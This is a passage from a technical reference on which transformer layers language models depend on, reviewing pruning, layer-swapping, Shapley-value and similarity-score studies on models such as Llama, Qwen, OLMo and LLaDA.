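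Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, followed the same pattern. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the 80-layer Llama-2 70B got worse as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers store knowledge while later ones do more complicated computation, such as reasoning. They also consider it possible that current training methods fail to make good use of the later layers.

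An even simpler rule keeps the last layer and deletes backwards from the one before it. After healing, this worked almost as well as choosing the block by its angle. The angle rule compares early and late blocks of the same size by how much they change the state, not by how much accuracy the model loses without them. The results therefore show that models can do without many late layers for some purposes, but not that late layers matter less than early ones.

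### Removing one layer at a time

The later result comes from an appendix to a paper about training very deep models. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removed each layer in turn from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which have 80 layers each. They scored each removal by the rise in perplexity on C4:

$$\Delta \text{PPL}_i = \text{PPL}_{\text{without layer } i} - \text{PPL}_{\text{full model}}$$

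Removing the first layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, above 10,000. At a perplexity of 10,000, a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10,000 equally likely ones. Beyond the first layer, removing deeper layers raised perplexity more, and Chen and Wei conclude that shallower layers are more redundant and deeper ones increasingly important.

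They found the same growth with depth in two models that they trained themselves on the same 250 billion tokens. One had the standard design, called Pre-LN, which rescales the input to each sublayer to a standard size but leaves the residual stream alone. The other had their own design, Keel, which also rescales the stream after every addition:

$$\text{Pre-LN:}\quad h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(\text{LN}(h_l))$$

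$$\text{Keel:}\quad h_{l+1} = \text{LN}\bigl(\alpha h_l + f_l(\text{LN}(h_l))\bigr)$$

Here LN is the rescaling step and $\alpha$ equals the total number of sublayers. Removing a shallow layer did more damage in the Keel model than in the Pre-LN model, so the design affects how much a network relies on its shallow layers. In their introduction, Chen and Wei repeat the common view that Pre-LN reduces the contribution of deeper layers. Their removal results suggest the opposite, at least when measured by perplexity.

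Smaller models show a somewhat different pattern. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 or 32 layers) without retraining, then compared their predictions with those of the intact models on a million tokens of text. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Deleting the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on a wrong one. Deleting a layer at the end did more harm than deleting one in the middle, which did little.

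Lad and colleagues also swapped neighbouring layers, so that layer $l+1$ ran before layer $l$. In the middle of the network, this did less harm than deleting a layer. Layers there can evidently perform much of their function without the previous layer's output added to their input. Swapping the first two layers was as severely damaging as deleting the first. Swapping the last two was similarly harmful in some models, though the GPT-2 models' predictions largely stayed the same.

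No model in these studies could do without its first layer, and Gromov and colleagues advise against ever dropping the last one because it changes the state so much. For the layers in between, Lad and colleagues found little damage at any depth, while Chen and Wei found damage that rose steadily with depth. That rise contradicts the first reason Gromov and colleagues gave for expecting late layers to be easier to remove. Deleting an early layer does disturb more layers, but it also leaves more layers that could compensate for the deletion.

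### How retraining and scoring change the result

The number of layers removed doesn't explain why late layers look dispensable in one experiment and important in the other. If removing one late layer does noticeable harm, removing thirty should do more, yet removing over thirty of Llama-2 70B's 80 layers had little effect on its MMLU score. Removing one continuous block has an advantage over removing the same number of scattered layers, because it leaves only one place where a layer receives input unlike what it received in training. But removing a single layer also leaves only one such place, so this advantage doesn't explain the difference either.

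Retraining explains much more. Without it, when layers were deleted from Llama-2 70B by the simple rule of working backwards from the second-to-last, accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ fell quickly towards chance. The loss on C4 (the logarithm of perplexity) also rose quickly, even when few layers were missing. Under similar conditions, therefore, Gromov and colleagues found much the same as Chen and Wei, that the late layers mattered a good deal to a model that had not been retrained after losing them.

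Healing then removed most of the difference between the two pruning rules. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model anything new. This is plausible for MMLU, since a little web text is unlikely to restore the answers to exam questions. It is less clear for the loss on C4, because healing trains the model to reduce that loss, and the remaining layers may have taken over some of what the deleted ones did. Testing the model before healing shows what the original network was using, because the network has not yet learned to do without the deleted layers.

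Retraining isn't the whole explanation, because MMLU accuracy held up over a wide range even when the block with the smallest angle was deleted without healing. This result depends on the score used, since a deletion can shrink the right option's lead without changing accuracy. If it lowers the probability of the right option from 70% to 40% and raises each of the other three from 10% to 20%, the model still gets the question right, but the perplexity on that answer rises by a factor of 1.75. Perplexity on running text reflects such losses at every token.

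Accuracy can also collapse while loss changes gradually. In the healed models, the loss on C4 rose slowly and smoothly even as MMLU accuracy collapsed, and for Llama-2 70B it continued to do so until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A model can therefore still predict ordinary text tolerably well after it has lost the ability to answer exam questions. Gromov and colleagues do not explain why healing smooths the loss curve but not the accuracy curve.

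### Choosing an answer and writing one

How important a layer appears depends on how the model has to answer, even when the questions are the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, and scored MMLU in three ways. Two are likelihood-based, which means comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers without having it generate text. In the third, the model generates text until it reaches a final answer.

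Under likelihood-based scoring, removing layers did much damage only when they were the earliest ones. Removing middle and later layers also lowered scores substantially when the models had to generate answers. Much of the evidence that late layers are dispensable comes from multiple-choice tests, and Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based scores seriously underestimate the harm from compression.

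One reason deleting layers harms generated answers more than results on likelihood-based tests may be that errors accumulate. A likelihood-based test requires one prediction, whereas a generated answer requires many good predictions in a row, and the model bases later predictions on any mistakes it has already made. If a deletion gave each token an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong token ruined the answer, only about 37% of 100-token answers would be correct.

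Gromov and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-2 70B and found little support for it. They had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed fairly flat as they removed layers. But the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so its accuracy had less room to fall before reaching chance. Their model was also about nine times as large as the models Song and colleagues tested. The length of the answer may matter more in small models, but neither study varied model size and answer format together.

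The type of task also matters. The largest drops in accuracy that Song and colleagues found with likelihood-based scoring of Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

| Task | Largest drop | Where removal did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value by its key | 80 points | First few layers |
| HellaSwag | 30 points | Early layers |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 6 points | Early and middle layers |

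In the older Llama-1 7B, removing certain middle layers also hurt performance on the lookup task, so which layers matter can vary between models even for one simple task.

The HellaSwag result seems to contradict Gromov and colleagues, who found that any pruning lowered scores on this test. The number of layers removed probably matters here. Removing any one middle or late layer from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the score, and sometimes raised it slightly, whereas Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks of layers from a different model. Gromov and colleagues also treat the test as an example of reasoning that needs deep layers, while Song and colleagues treat it as an example of common sense that needs shallow ones. We can't use the label "reasoning" to predict which layers a task will need.

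### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four overlapping stages, which would explain why the ends of the network are more sensitive than the middle. They support this proposal with measurements on 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation (first layers) | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer is ruinous |
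| Feature engineering (up to about the midpoint) | Work out what the words mean in context | A simple classifier that reads the residual stream is best at telling word senses apart near the middle |
| Prediction ensembling (from about the midpoint) | Turn these features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
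| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP writes are largest |

Evidence about the middle stages also comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to see what the model would predict there. Until about the midpoint of the model, these predictions were spread over many tokens, even though the state already contained considerable information about meaning. After that, the predictions narrowed steadily.

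"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to the same prediction. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to judge from neuron activity in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that combined several neurons promoting "-ing" did better than those that used only one. If many neurons in different layers support the same prediction, losing one layer should seldom change it. Veit and colleagues made a similar argument about paths through residual image classifiers.

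To test sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice instead of deleting it. Repeating a block in the later half of the network made the final predictions more concentrated. Repeating blocks at 80–90% of the depth also improved scores on some benchmarks. If late layers sharpen predictions, deleting them should flatten a model's probabilities more often than it changes their order. That would raise perplexity before it lowered multiple-choice accuracy, as in the experiments above, although they did not test this prediction.

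Most of the evidence for the stages concerns what information is present at each depth, rather than what each layer contributes. For example, a classifier may be able to identify word senses from the middle of the network even if later layers don't use that information. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

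A model can tolerate the loss of any one middle layer and still depend on components within those layers. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose activity, combined with another head's, carries information that neither head carries alone. These heads were most common in the middle layers. In three models, switching off heads starting with those that showed this property most strongly changed the output more than switching off the same number at random. Adding noise to the top quarter of heads also reduced mathematical accuracy more than adding noise to random heads. Such damage is spread over several layers, so neighbouring layers may be less able to compensate for it.

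### Shapley values and cornerstone layers

Deleting one layer from an otherwise complete network measures its importance in only one setting. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over many. It imagines the layers joining the network one by one, and gives each layer the average amount by which it raises the score on joining, over all possible orders. In the three-layer example from the start of this reference, layer 1 raises the output by 1 if it joins before layer 2 and by 4 if it joins after, and each happens in half of the orders:

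$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 = 2.5$$

Layer 2 adds either 0 or 3, for an average of 1.5, and layer 3 always adds 2. The Shapley values sum to the full output of 6, unlike the drops from deleting each layer separately. Deleting layer 2 reduced the output more than deleting layer 3, but layer 2 has a lower Shapley value because the calculation splits the credit for its 3 between layers 1 and 2.

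*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to attention and MLP sublayers separately. A few early sublayers, called cornerstone layers, received a disproportionate share of the total. In both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, two of these were the attention and MLP sublayers of layer 0, the first layer. The third was the MLP sublayer of layer 1 in the 8B model and of layer 3 in the 70B model. Removing a single cornerstone layer could reduce a model to random guessing. The top three sublayers had a larger share of the total in larger models.

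The method itself causes part of this concentration. Without layer 0, the model can only guess, and adding any other layer doesn't improve its score. The method therefore gives layer 0 part of the credit for every later layer's work, just as it gives layer 1 part of the credit for layer 2's work in the example. A high Shapley value is good evidence that the rest of the network depends on a layer, but it doesn't show that the layer does most of the computation. A 32-layer network has 64 sublayers and therefore $2^{64}$ possible combinations, so researchers have to estimate the values from a small sample of them.

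### Layers that mathematics depends on

For mathematics, the damage can be concentrated much later in the network. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), and tested the models on GSM8K and the harder MATH500. The largest drops came from removing layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing the critical layers cut accuracy by 60–80%. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23, whereas removing the earliest layers left both models unable to write coherently.

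The same layers were critical in four versions of each model:

- the base model, trained only to predict text;
- a version trained to follow instructions;
- a version trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model;
- a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The additional training improved mathematical performance without changing which layers were critical, and the same layers were critical at all five difficulty levels. Nepal and colleagues conclude that this structure forms during the initial training on text. In each family, all four versions come from one base model or a close relative, so the result shows that later training preserves the structure, but not that a model trained from scratch would develop critical layers at the same depths.

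On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, no layer stood out in the same way, and the largest drops were only 10–30%. Nepal and colleagues take this as a sign that mathematics needs specialised layers and factual recall does not. But solutions to mathematics problems are also much longer than TriviaQA answers, which are usually a name or a short phrase, so there are more places for an error to occur. The comparison would be more convincing with factual questions that require long answers. Zeroing can also do harm by feeding misleading values to later layers, as Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small, so a large drop doesn't prove that layer 23 performs a mathematical operation.

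To investigate why these layers are critical, Nepal and colleagues grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their states at each depth. On mathematics problems, the groups differed most from those at layer 0 around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, the regions that contain the critical layers. They offer this only as a first hypothesis because it rests on one prompt for each type of task.

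Song and colleagues also found that mathematics depends on particular layers, but not always late ones. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the final layer, counting from zero) sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K. Within layer 35, removing any one of a few attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others made little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early and middle layers mattered most, which fits the position of layers 15 and 18. Gromov and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs deep layers, but this is too general, because mathematical performance often depends on a few layers whose position varies with the model family.

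### A diffusion model with redundant early layers

All the models above are autoregressive, meaning they write text one token after another. A diffusion language model starts from a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fills them in over several steps, using context from both sides. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture. In Llama, the early layers produced distinct states and the later ones more similar states. In LLaDA, the early layers produced states that resembled each other, and some were almost identical to those of layers more than 15 positions away.

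Similar states don't prove that a layer is unnecessary, so Conzelmann and colleagues also tested how well the layers tolerated losing weights. They set half of each model's weights to zero rather than deleting whole layers, and varied the share from 58% in the first layer to 42% in the last, or the reverse. Removing more weights from the early layers gave accuracy 8.4 percentage points higher than removing more from the late ones in LLaDA, but 8.4 points lower in Llama.

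LLaDA's early layers are still not dispensable as a whole. One channel (one of the numbers in the state at each token) stays very large throughout the first half of the network. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed it, accuracy on a small sample of GSM8K fell from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated one word over and over. Removing the largest channel in Llama lowered accuracy by only 4 points. LLaDA's large channel also makes its early states look more alike, but even without that channel they are more alike than Llama's.

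The cause seems to be the way the model is trained. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models of 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one autoregressively and one by diffusion. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the autoregressive one. Among the last four, it was 0.787 and 0.829. The small diffusion model also did better when its early layers lost more weights than its late ones. It had no dominant channel, so early redundancy doesn't require one.

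Not every diffusion model has this pattern. DREAM-7B began as a copy of the autoregressive Qwen-2.5-7B, and its layers still resemble Qwen's after further training by diffusion. It is also uncertain whether LLaDA's early layers would be the easiest to delete outright. Gromov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sajjad and colleagues of small BERT-style models, an older type that, like LLaDA, learns by filling in hidden tokens. The early layers of those models were also more similar to each other than the later ones were, but dropping the final layers worked best.

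## OLMo's layer 16 and the limits of similarity scores

Deleting each layer in turn and testing the model is slow, so many researchers instead run the intact model and consider a layer unimportant if its output points in almost the same direction as its input. Gromov and colleagues chose layers to prune this way, and others have used the rule to infer which layers a model needs.

The usual measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

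$$s_l = 1 - \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}$$

A score of 0 means the layer leaves the direction of the state unchanged, and a score of 1 means it turns the state through a right angle. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives the Block Influence score as the average of this quantity over many tokens and texts. Men and colleagues introduced the score with their pruning method, ShortGPT.

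Suppose a state has only two numbers and enters a layer as (10, 0). If the layer adds (0, 1), the state leaves as (10, 1). The cosine between the two states is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995, so the score, which is one minus the cosine, is about 0.005. Adding (0, 10) instead would score about 0.29. But adding (10, 0) would score exactly 0, because it doubles the state's length without changing its direction.

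The score also depends on how much earlier layers have written. If the state is (100, 0) instead of (10, 0), the same write of (0, 1) scores only 0.00005. Sok and colleagues note that in standard Pre-LN models, writes become smaller relative to the residual stream as depth increases. This tends to lower the scores of later layers, but a given write makes the same direct contribution to the logits at any depth.

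### What the model loses without layer 16

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested whether similarity scores reflect a layer's importance by deleting layers and measuring the loss in accuracy. Their clearest counterexample is layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model with 32 layers. Its similarity score is very low, yet deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the model then did no better than random guessing.

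They propose using the damage itself as the score. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the layer's relevance is

$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\; 0)}{A - r}$$

For example, if deleting a layer lowers accuracy from 80% to 45% on a test with four options, the score is $1 - 20/55$, or about 0.64. A score of 1 means the model has fallen to guessing or below, and a negative score means it does better without the layer. The score is meaningless if the intact model is no better than guessing. The 66% for layer 16 is presumably a relative loss of this kind, since several datasets have only two options, which leaves little room for accuracy to fall by 66 percentage points.

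Hinostroza and colleagues then compared each layer's similarity score with the change in accuracy after its deletion, for the 28 middle layers of OLMo, Mistral and Pythia on all ten datasets. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. It is negative because deleting a layer that turns the state further should reduce accuracy more. Squaring the correlations shows that similarity accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the change in accuracy.

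The correlations exclude the first two and last two layers of each model as obvious outliers. Including them would probably have raised the correlations, but people who prune models already know to keep those layers and need a score that can rank the ones in between.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a random order of 28 layers would misplace a layer 96.4% of the time, and even a good score would often be off by a place or two. They counted more serious errors in 53.6% of cases.

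Similarity scores can work much better in other models. In VGGT-Ω, one of the multi-view vision models described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found correlations above 0.90 between cosine-based scores and the measured damage from deleting runs of layers, from a single layer to all 48. A longer run usually changes the state more, and deleting it does more damage, which by itself produces a strong correlation. Ranking single middle layers is harder because their similarity scores differ much less.

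### How a small write can decide the answer

Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that the similarity score can fail completely. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any small number $\epsilon$, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly but gets every answer wrong if a particular middle layer is deleted. That layer has a similarity score of $\epsilon$, and every other layer has a higher score.

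The proof requires a later layer to amplify the small change that the crucial layer makes. It also requires the state to contain numbers that don't affect the output, so that other layers can change the state a great deal without affecting the output.

A simplified version of their construction uses a state of three numbers. The first two are the logits of the right and the wrong class, and the output doesn't depend on the third. The state begins as (0, 1, 0), so the wrong class is ahead. Layer 1 adds 10 to the third number, and layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 computes 10 times the first number, adds the result to the first number, and subtracts 10 from the third. The final state is (11, 1, 0), so the right class has the higher logit.

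| | State after the layer | Similarity score | Logits if the layer is deleted (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 | 11, 1 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | 0, 1 |
| Layer 3 | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 | 1, 1 |

Layer 1 has the highest similarity score, but deleting it leaves both logits unchanged. Layer 2 has the lowest, and deleting it reverses the answer. Replacing each 10 with 100 lowers layer 2's score to 0.00005, and larger numbers bring it arbitrarily close to 0.

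Layer 2 has a small direct effect and a large total effect. It directly adds only 1 to the right class's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by 11 because layer 3 then has nothing to amplify. The similarity score compares the states immediately before and after one layer, so it cannot measure what happens in later layers.

The theorem shows only that such networks exist. Its general proof uses a hand-built model that represents each text as a single token, memorises its label and doesn't use attention. Hinostroza and colleagues take OLMo's layer 16 as a natural case of the same amplification, because the layer matters greatly despite its low score. However, they didn't trace what later layers do with its write. The write might instead be small but directly important, or later layers might depend on a constant value in it and process the state incorrectly once that value is gone, which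 would be the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Separating layer 16's direct effect from its total effect would help decide between these explanations.

### Which layers matter for which task

Similarity scores change little with the input text. He et al. (2024) concluded from this that some layers are unimportant for every task. But Hinostroza et al.'s accuracy-based scores varied significantly more between datasets. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and reduced it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%.

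Noise is probably not the main cause of this variation, though it could explain some of it, since each score comes from a limited number of examples. In Llama-3-8B (32 layers), scores based on about 500 examples resembled those based on 3,000.

A layer's importance also changed as other layers were removed. Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers from Mistral one at a time, recalculating the scores after each removal. On MathInstruct, deleting any one of several layers at first improved accuracy, but no longer did so once layer 23 was gone. Layer 31 became less important, possibly because it had been correcting for layer 23. Removing the eight layers with the lowest initial scores all at once would have reduced accuracy to 22%, compared with 44% for removing eight layers step by step.

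Gromov and colleagues had found that Llama-2 70B got worse at HellaSwag as soon as they removed any layers. Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated part of this pruning study with Llama-3-8B, choosing layers by how little their removal reduced accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions. The model still scored over 75% with 22% of its layers gone, compared with 79% when intact. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, it lost little accuracy without two of its layers. An immediate drop under similarity-based pruning therefore doesn't show that a task needs every layer.

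The new score accounts for only part of this result. Gromov and colleagues removed one continuous block, but Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time and recalculated the scores after each removal. When they used the similarity score stepwise too, the drop on HellaSwag also became less abrupt. In a separate comparison, stepwise removal of a quarter of the model left accuracy on HellaSwag at 71.5% with the accuracy-based score and 69.5% with the similarity score. The gap was much wider on the exam questions of MMLU, at 63.0% against 44.1%.

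### The cost of measuring accuracy

Unsurprisingly, choosing layers by accuracy preserves accuracy. The method depends heavily on the calibration data, which are the examples the researcher uses to choose the layers. These are the average results for Llama-3-8B on eight benchmarks after removing a quarter of the model without retraining. The intact model scores 70.0%.

| Calibration data | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by similarity |
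|---|---|---|
| The training set of each benchmark, with a separate pruned model for each | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| A mixture of 10% of all eight training sets | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| C4 web text | 50.2% | 59.7% |

On web text, the accuracy-based score did worse than every other method compared, and similarity did best. For such text, Hinostroza and colleagues counted only whether the model correctly predicted the last token of each example, which provides little information. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in their approach as a general account of layer importance, because a score that measures damage on one dataset is accurate there but may mislead about others. The similarity score is less accurate for any particular task but changes little with the data.

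Accuracy is also slow to measure. Running the model once per example gives similarity scores for all layers, but the accuracy-based score requires a separate run per example for each layer. Pruning a quarter of Llama-3-8B took an average of 4.6 hours with accuracy and 8.6 minutes with similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that pruning half of a 70-billion-parameter model with accuracy would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two high-end processors, depending on the dataset.

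The extra hours may not be worthwhile if the pruned model will be retrained. After retraining on each benchmark's own training set, the two methods achieved similar results at 25% pruning, with 60.5% and 59.6% of the possible improvement over guessing. At 50% pruning, the accuracy-based method did clearly better, with 42.2% compared with 31.2%. The damage from pruning, measured before retraining, is better evidence than similarity of what the intact model relies on. However, most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, which can understate the importance of late layers.

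### Copying a layer and exchanging two

A researcher can also compare two layers with each other, rather than one layer's input with its output, and remove one if they seem to do the same job. The result depends on how the researcher tests this. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, distinguishes two tests. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so the model runs the first layer twice and the second not at all. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run but in the opposite order.

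Suppose that one layer always adds 3 to a number and the next always subtracts 1. Together they add 2 in total, and swapping them doesn't change that. Replacing the second with a copy of the first makes the total 6. The two layers are therefore equivalent under a swap test but quite different under a replacement test.

Garcia scored each change by the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. For replacement, he copied in both directions and kept the worse result. He then used each test to select layers for removal, and measured the rise in perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text without retraining:

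| Model | Layers removed | Selected by interchange | Selected by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 1 | +2.5% | +11.2% |
| | 3 | +10.2% | +48.1% |
| | 5 | +45.4% | +116.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 1 | +9.2% | +9.2% |
| | 3 | +40.3% | +39.1% |
| | 5 | +85.0% | +84.7% |

In Qwen, interchange selected layers 15, 17 and 20, in the middle of the network, while replacement selected layers 28, 31 and 32, near the end. The interchange figures for three and five layers come from a variant that Garcia restricted to one region of the network. A variant that spread out the removals did somewhat worse with three layers (+15.3%), but still far better than replacement.

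In Llama, the interchange test selected layers 24, 25 and 26 for removal, and the replacement test selected layers 9, 10 and 11. Removing either set raised perplexity by the same amount, about 40%. By this measure, three consecutive layers about a third of the way through the model mattered as much as three at about four-fifths of its depth. Removing three randomly chosen layers (14, 19 and 22) also raised perplexity by about 40%, so neither test did better than chance in Llama when three layers were removed. In Qwen, removing three random layers raised perplexity by 17.2%, much less than removing the three selected by the replacement test.

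Garcia argues that interchange works in Qwen because two layers that can be swapped don't depend on each other's writes, so deleting one barely disturbs the other. This doesn't strictly follow, because two layers that each double the state can be swapped without any effect, even though the later layer's write depends strongly on the earlier one's. And even if the layers are independent, the deleted one may still have a large direct effect. In the example with 3 and −1, deleting either layer changes the total.

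The difference between the tests seems to develop during training, since it grew in two Pythia models as they were trained. Garcia found no simple architectural feature that predicts which models will show it, and he recommends running both tests on each model. He also reports that removing the three layers Block Influence selected in Llama raised perplexity by 489.5%. But those were layers 2, 3 and 5, and similarity scores usually select middle or late layers, so this result is weak evidence against the score as other researchers use it.

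### Redundant for what purpose

Measuring damage directly still requires deciding what counts as damage. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and defined damage in two ways. One definition was the rise in perplexity on C4, and the other was based on the margin by which the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. For each definition, they used seven procedures to search for the least harmful set of layers to remove.

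The procedures mostly removed a continuous stretch of middle-to-late layers when they minimised perplexity, but removed more widely scattered layers when they used the answer margin. Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the objective and the data used to judge it, and is not a fixed property of a trained network.

The two definitions can produce strikingly different models that get similar test results. With the simplest search procedure and nine layers removed, Qwen3-8B compared with the intact model as follows:

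| | Average perplexity on three sets of text | Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Layers chosen by perplexity | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Layers chosen by answer margin | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The last model has lost almost all ability to predict ordinary text, yet answers multiple-choice questions about as well as the second. Sok and colleagues found a milder conflict between perplexity and accuracy when they pruned attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. At a pruning ratio of 25%, their method gave a perplexity of 20.6 and an average accuracy of 63%, while a rival method gave a better perplexity of 10.8 but only 57% accuracy.

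Kim and colleagues changed the objective and the text together, so it's unclear which change was responsible. They also used only 64 calibration examples and one random seed. They claim that the choice of objective and text matters more than the search procedure, which holds for perplexity in most of their comparisons but not for accuracy. Changing the objective and text moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 percentage points, while changing the search procedure moved it by up to 7.5. Removing the nine layers that another search procedure selected using the same answer-margin objective left Qwen3-8B with a perplexity of 61 and an accuracy of 60.6%.

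In Qwen3-8B, too, the choice of redundant layers varied even when the objective was fixed. The seven procedures each removed seven layers to keep perplexity low, but together they selected 19 different layers, and no layer appeared in all seven selections. Several of these selections did similar damage, so a layer's absence from the best set found for removal is weak evidence that the model needs it. Another set that includes the layer may be nearly as good.

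## Llama 3.1 70B: effects on the current token and on later tokens

Most of the experiments on language models so far removed a layer at every token and scored the result with a single number. But what a layer writes at one token can affect the predictions both at that token and at later ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured these effects separately in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, they found late layers matter for the prediction at the current token but hardly affect predictions at later tokens.

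### Following a change through the network

They ran the model on ten GSM8K problems and recorded what every layer wrote. Then they skipped one layer, $s$, let all the layers after it respond, and compared each later layer's new write with its original one. If $w_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ is the write of layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar{w}_l$ is its write after the skip, the effect of layer $s$ on layer $l$ at one token is

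$$\frac{\|\bar{w}_l - w_l\|}{\|w_l\|}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$'s write did not change, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the original write. In the three-layer network from the start of this reference, skipping layer 1 changes layer 2's write from 3 to 0, a relative change of 1, and does not change layer 3's write.

For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and problems. A small maximum is good evidence that a layer does little, because no token changed by more than that, but a large one is weaker evidence that a layer does a lot, because a single unusual token can produce it. They also measured how much skipping a layer changed the model's predictions, using the distance between the next-token probabilities before and after the skip.

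A second version of the experiment skips layer $s$ only at tokens up to a chosen position and measures the change only in the tokens after it. The later tokens still pass through all 80 layers, so any change in them must come through the attention sublayers above layer $s$. The last layer always scores zero because there are no attention sublayers above it.

### Late layers and the current prediction

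Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed what many later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the additions of the layers after it much less, and it had very little effect on either the layers' additions or the model's predictions at later tokens.

But when the skip included the token whose prediction was being scored, layers in the second half were about as important as those in the first. The abstract doesn't make this clear, since a reader could easily take "much smaller effect on future computations and output predictions" to include the current prediction. The appendix describes the late layers as making important but mostly independent refinements to the current prediction.

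If a layer changes the current prediction but barely changes other layers' outputs, its effect on that prediction must be mostly direct. Each late layer seems to add its own correction to the logits, which later layers don't build on much. This would explain why removing late layers raised perplexity in Chen and Wei's experiments but had little effect on multiple-choice scores in those of Gromov and colleagues.

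The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 behaved like the 70B model, as did a 70B version trained to follow instructions. The contrast between the first and second halves was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In the largest of them, Qwen3-32B (64 layers), the early layers made little use of one another's outputs from previous tokens. Much information began to pass between tokens only around layer 40, and a single layer seemed to move most of it. Late layers still had little effect on later predictions, but the most influential part of this model was past its midpoint.

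Logit lens results also suggest late refinement. Csordás and colleagues used the lens to read a prediction from each intermediate state, then compared it with the final prediction using KL divergence and the overlap between the five most likely tokens. The intermediate predictions began to converge on the final one around the middle of the network. The researchers concluded that the second half mostly adjusts a probability distribution, which they consider wasteful because many practical uses depend only on the few most likely tokens.

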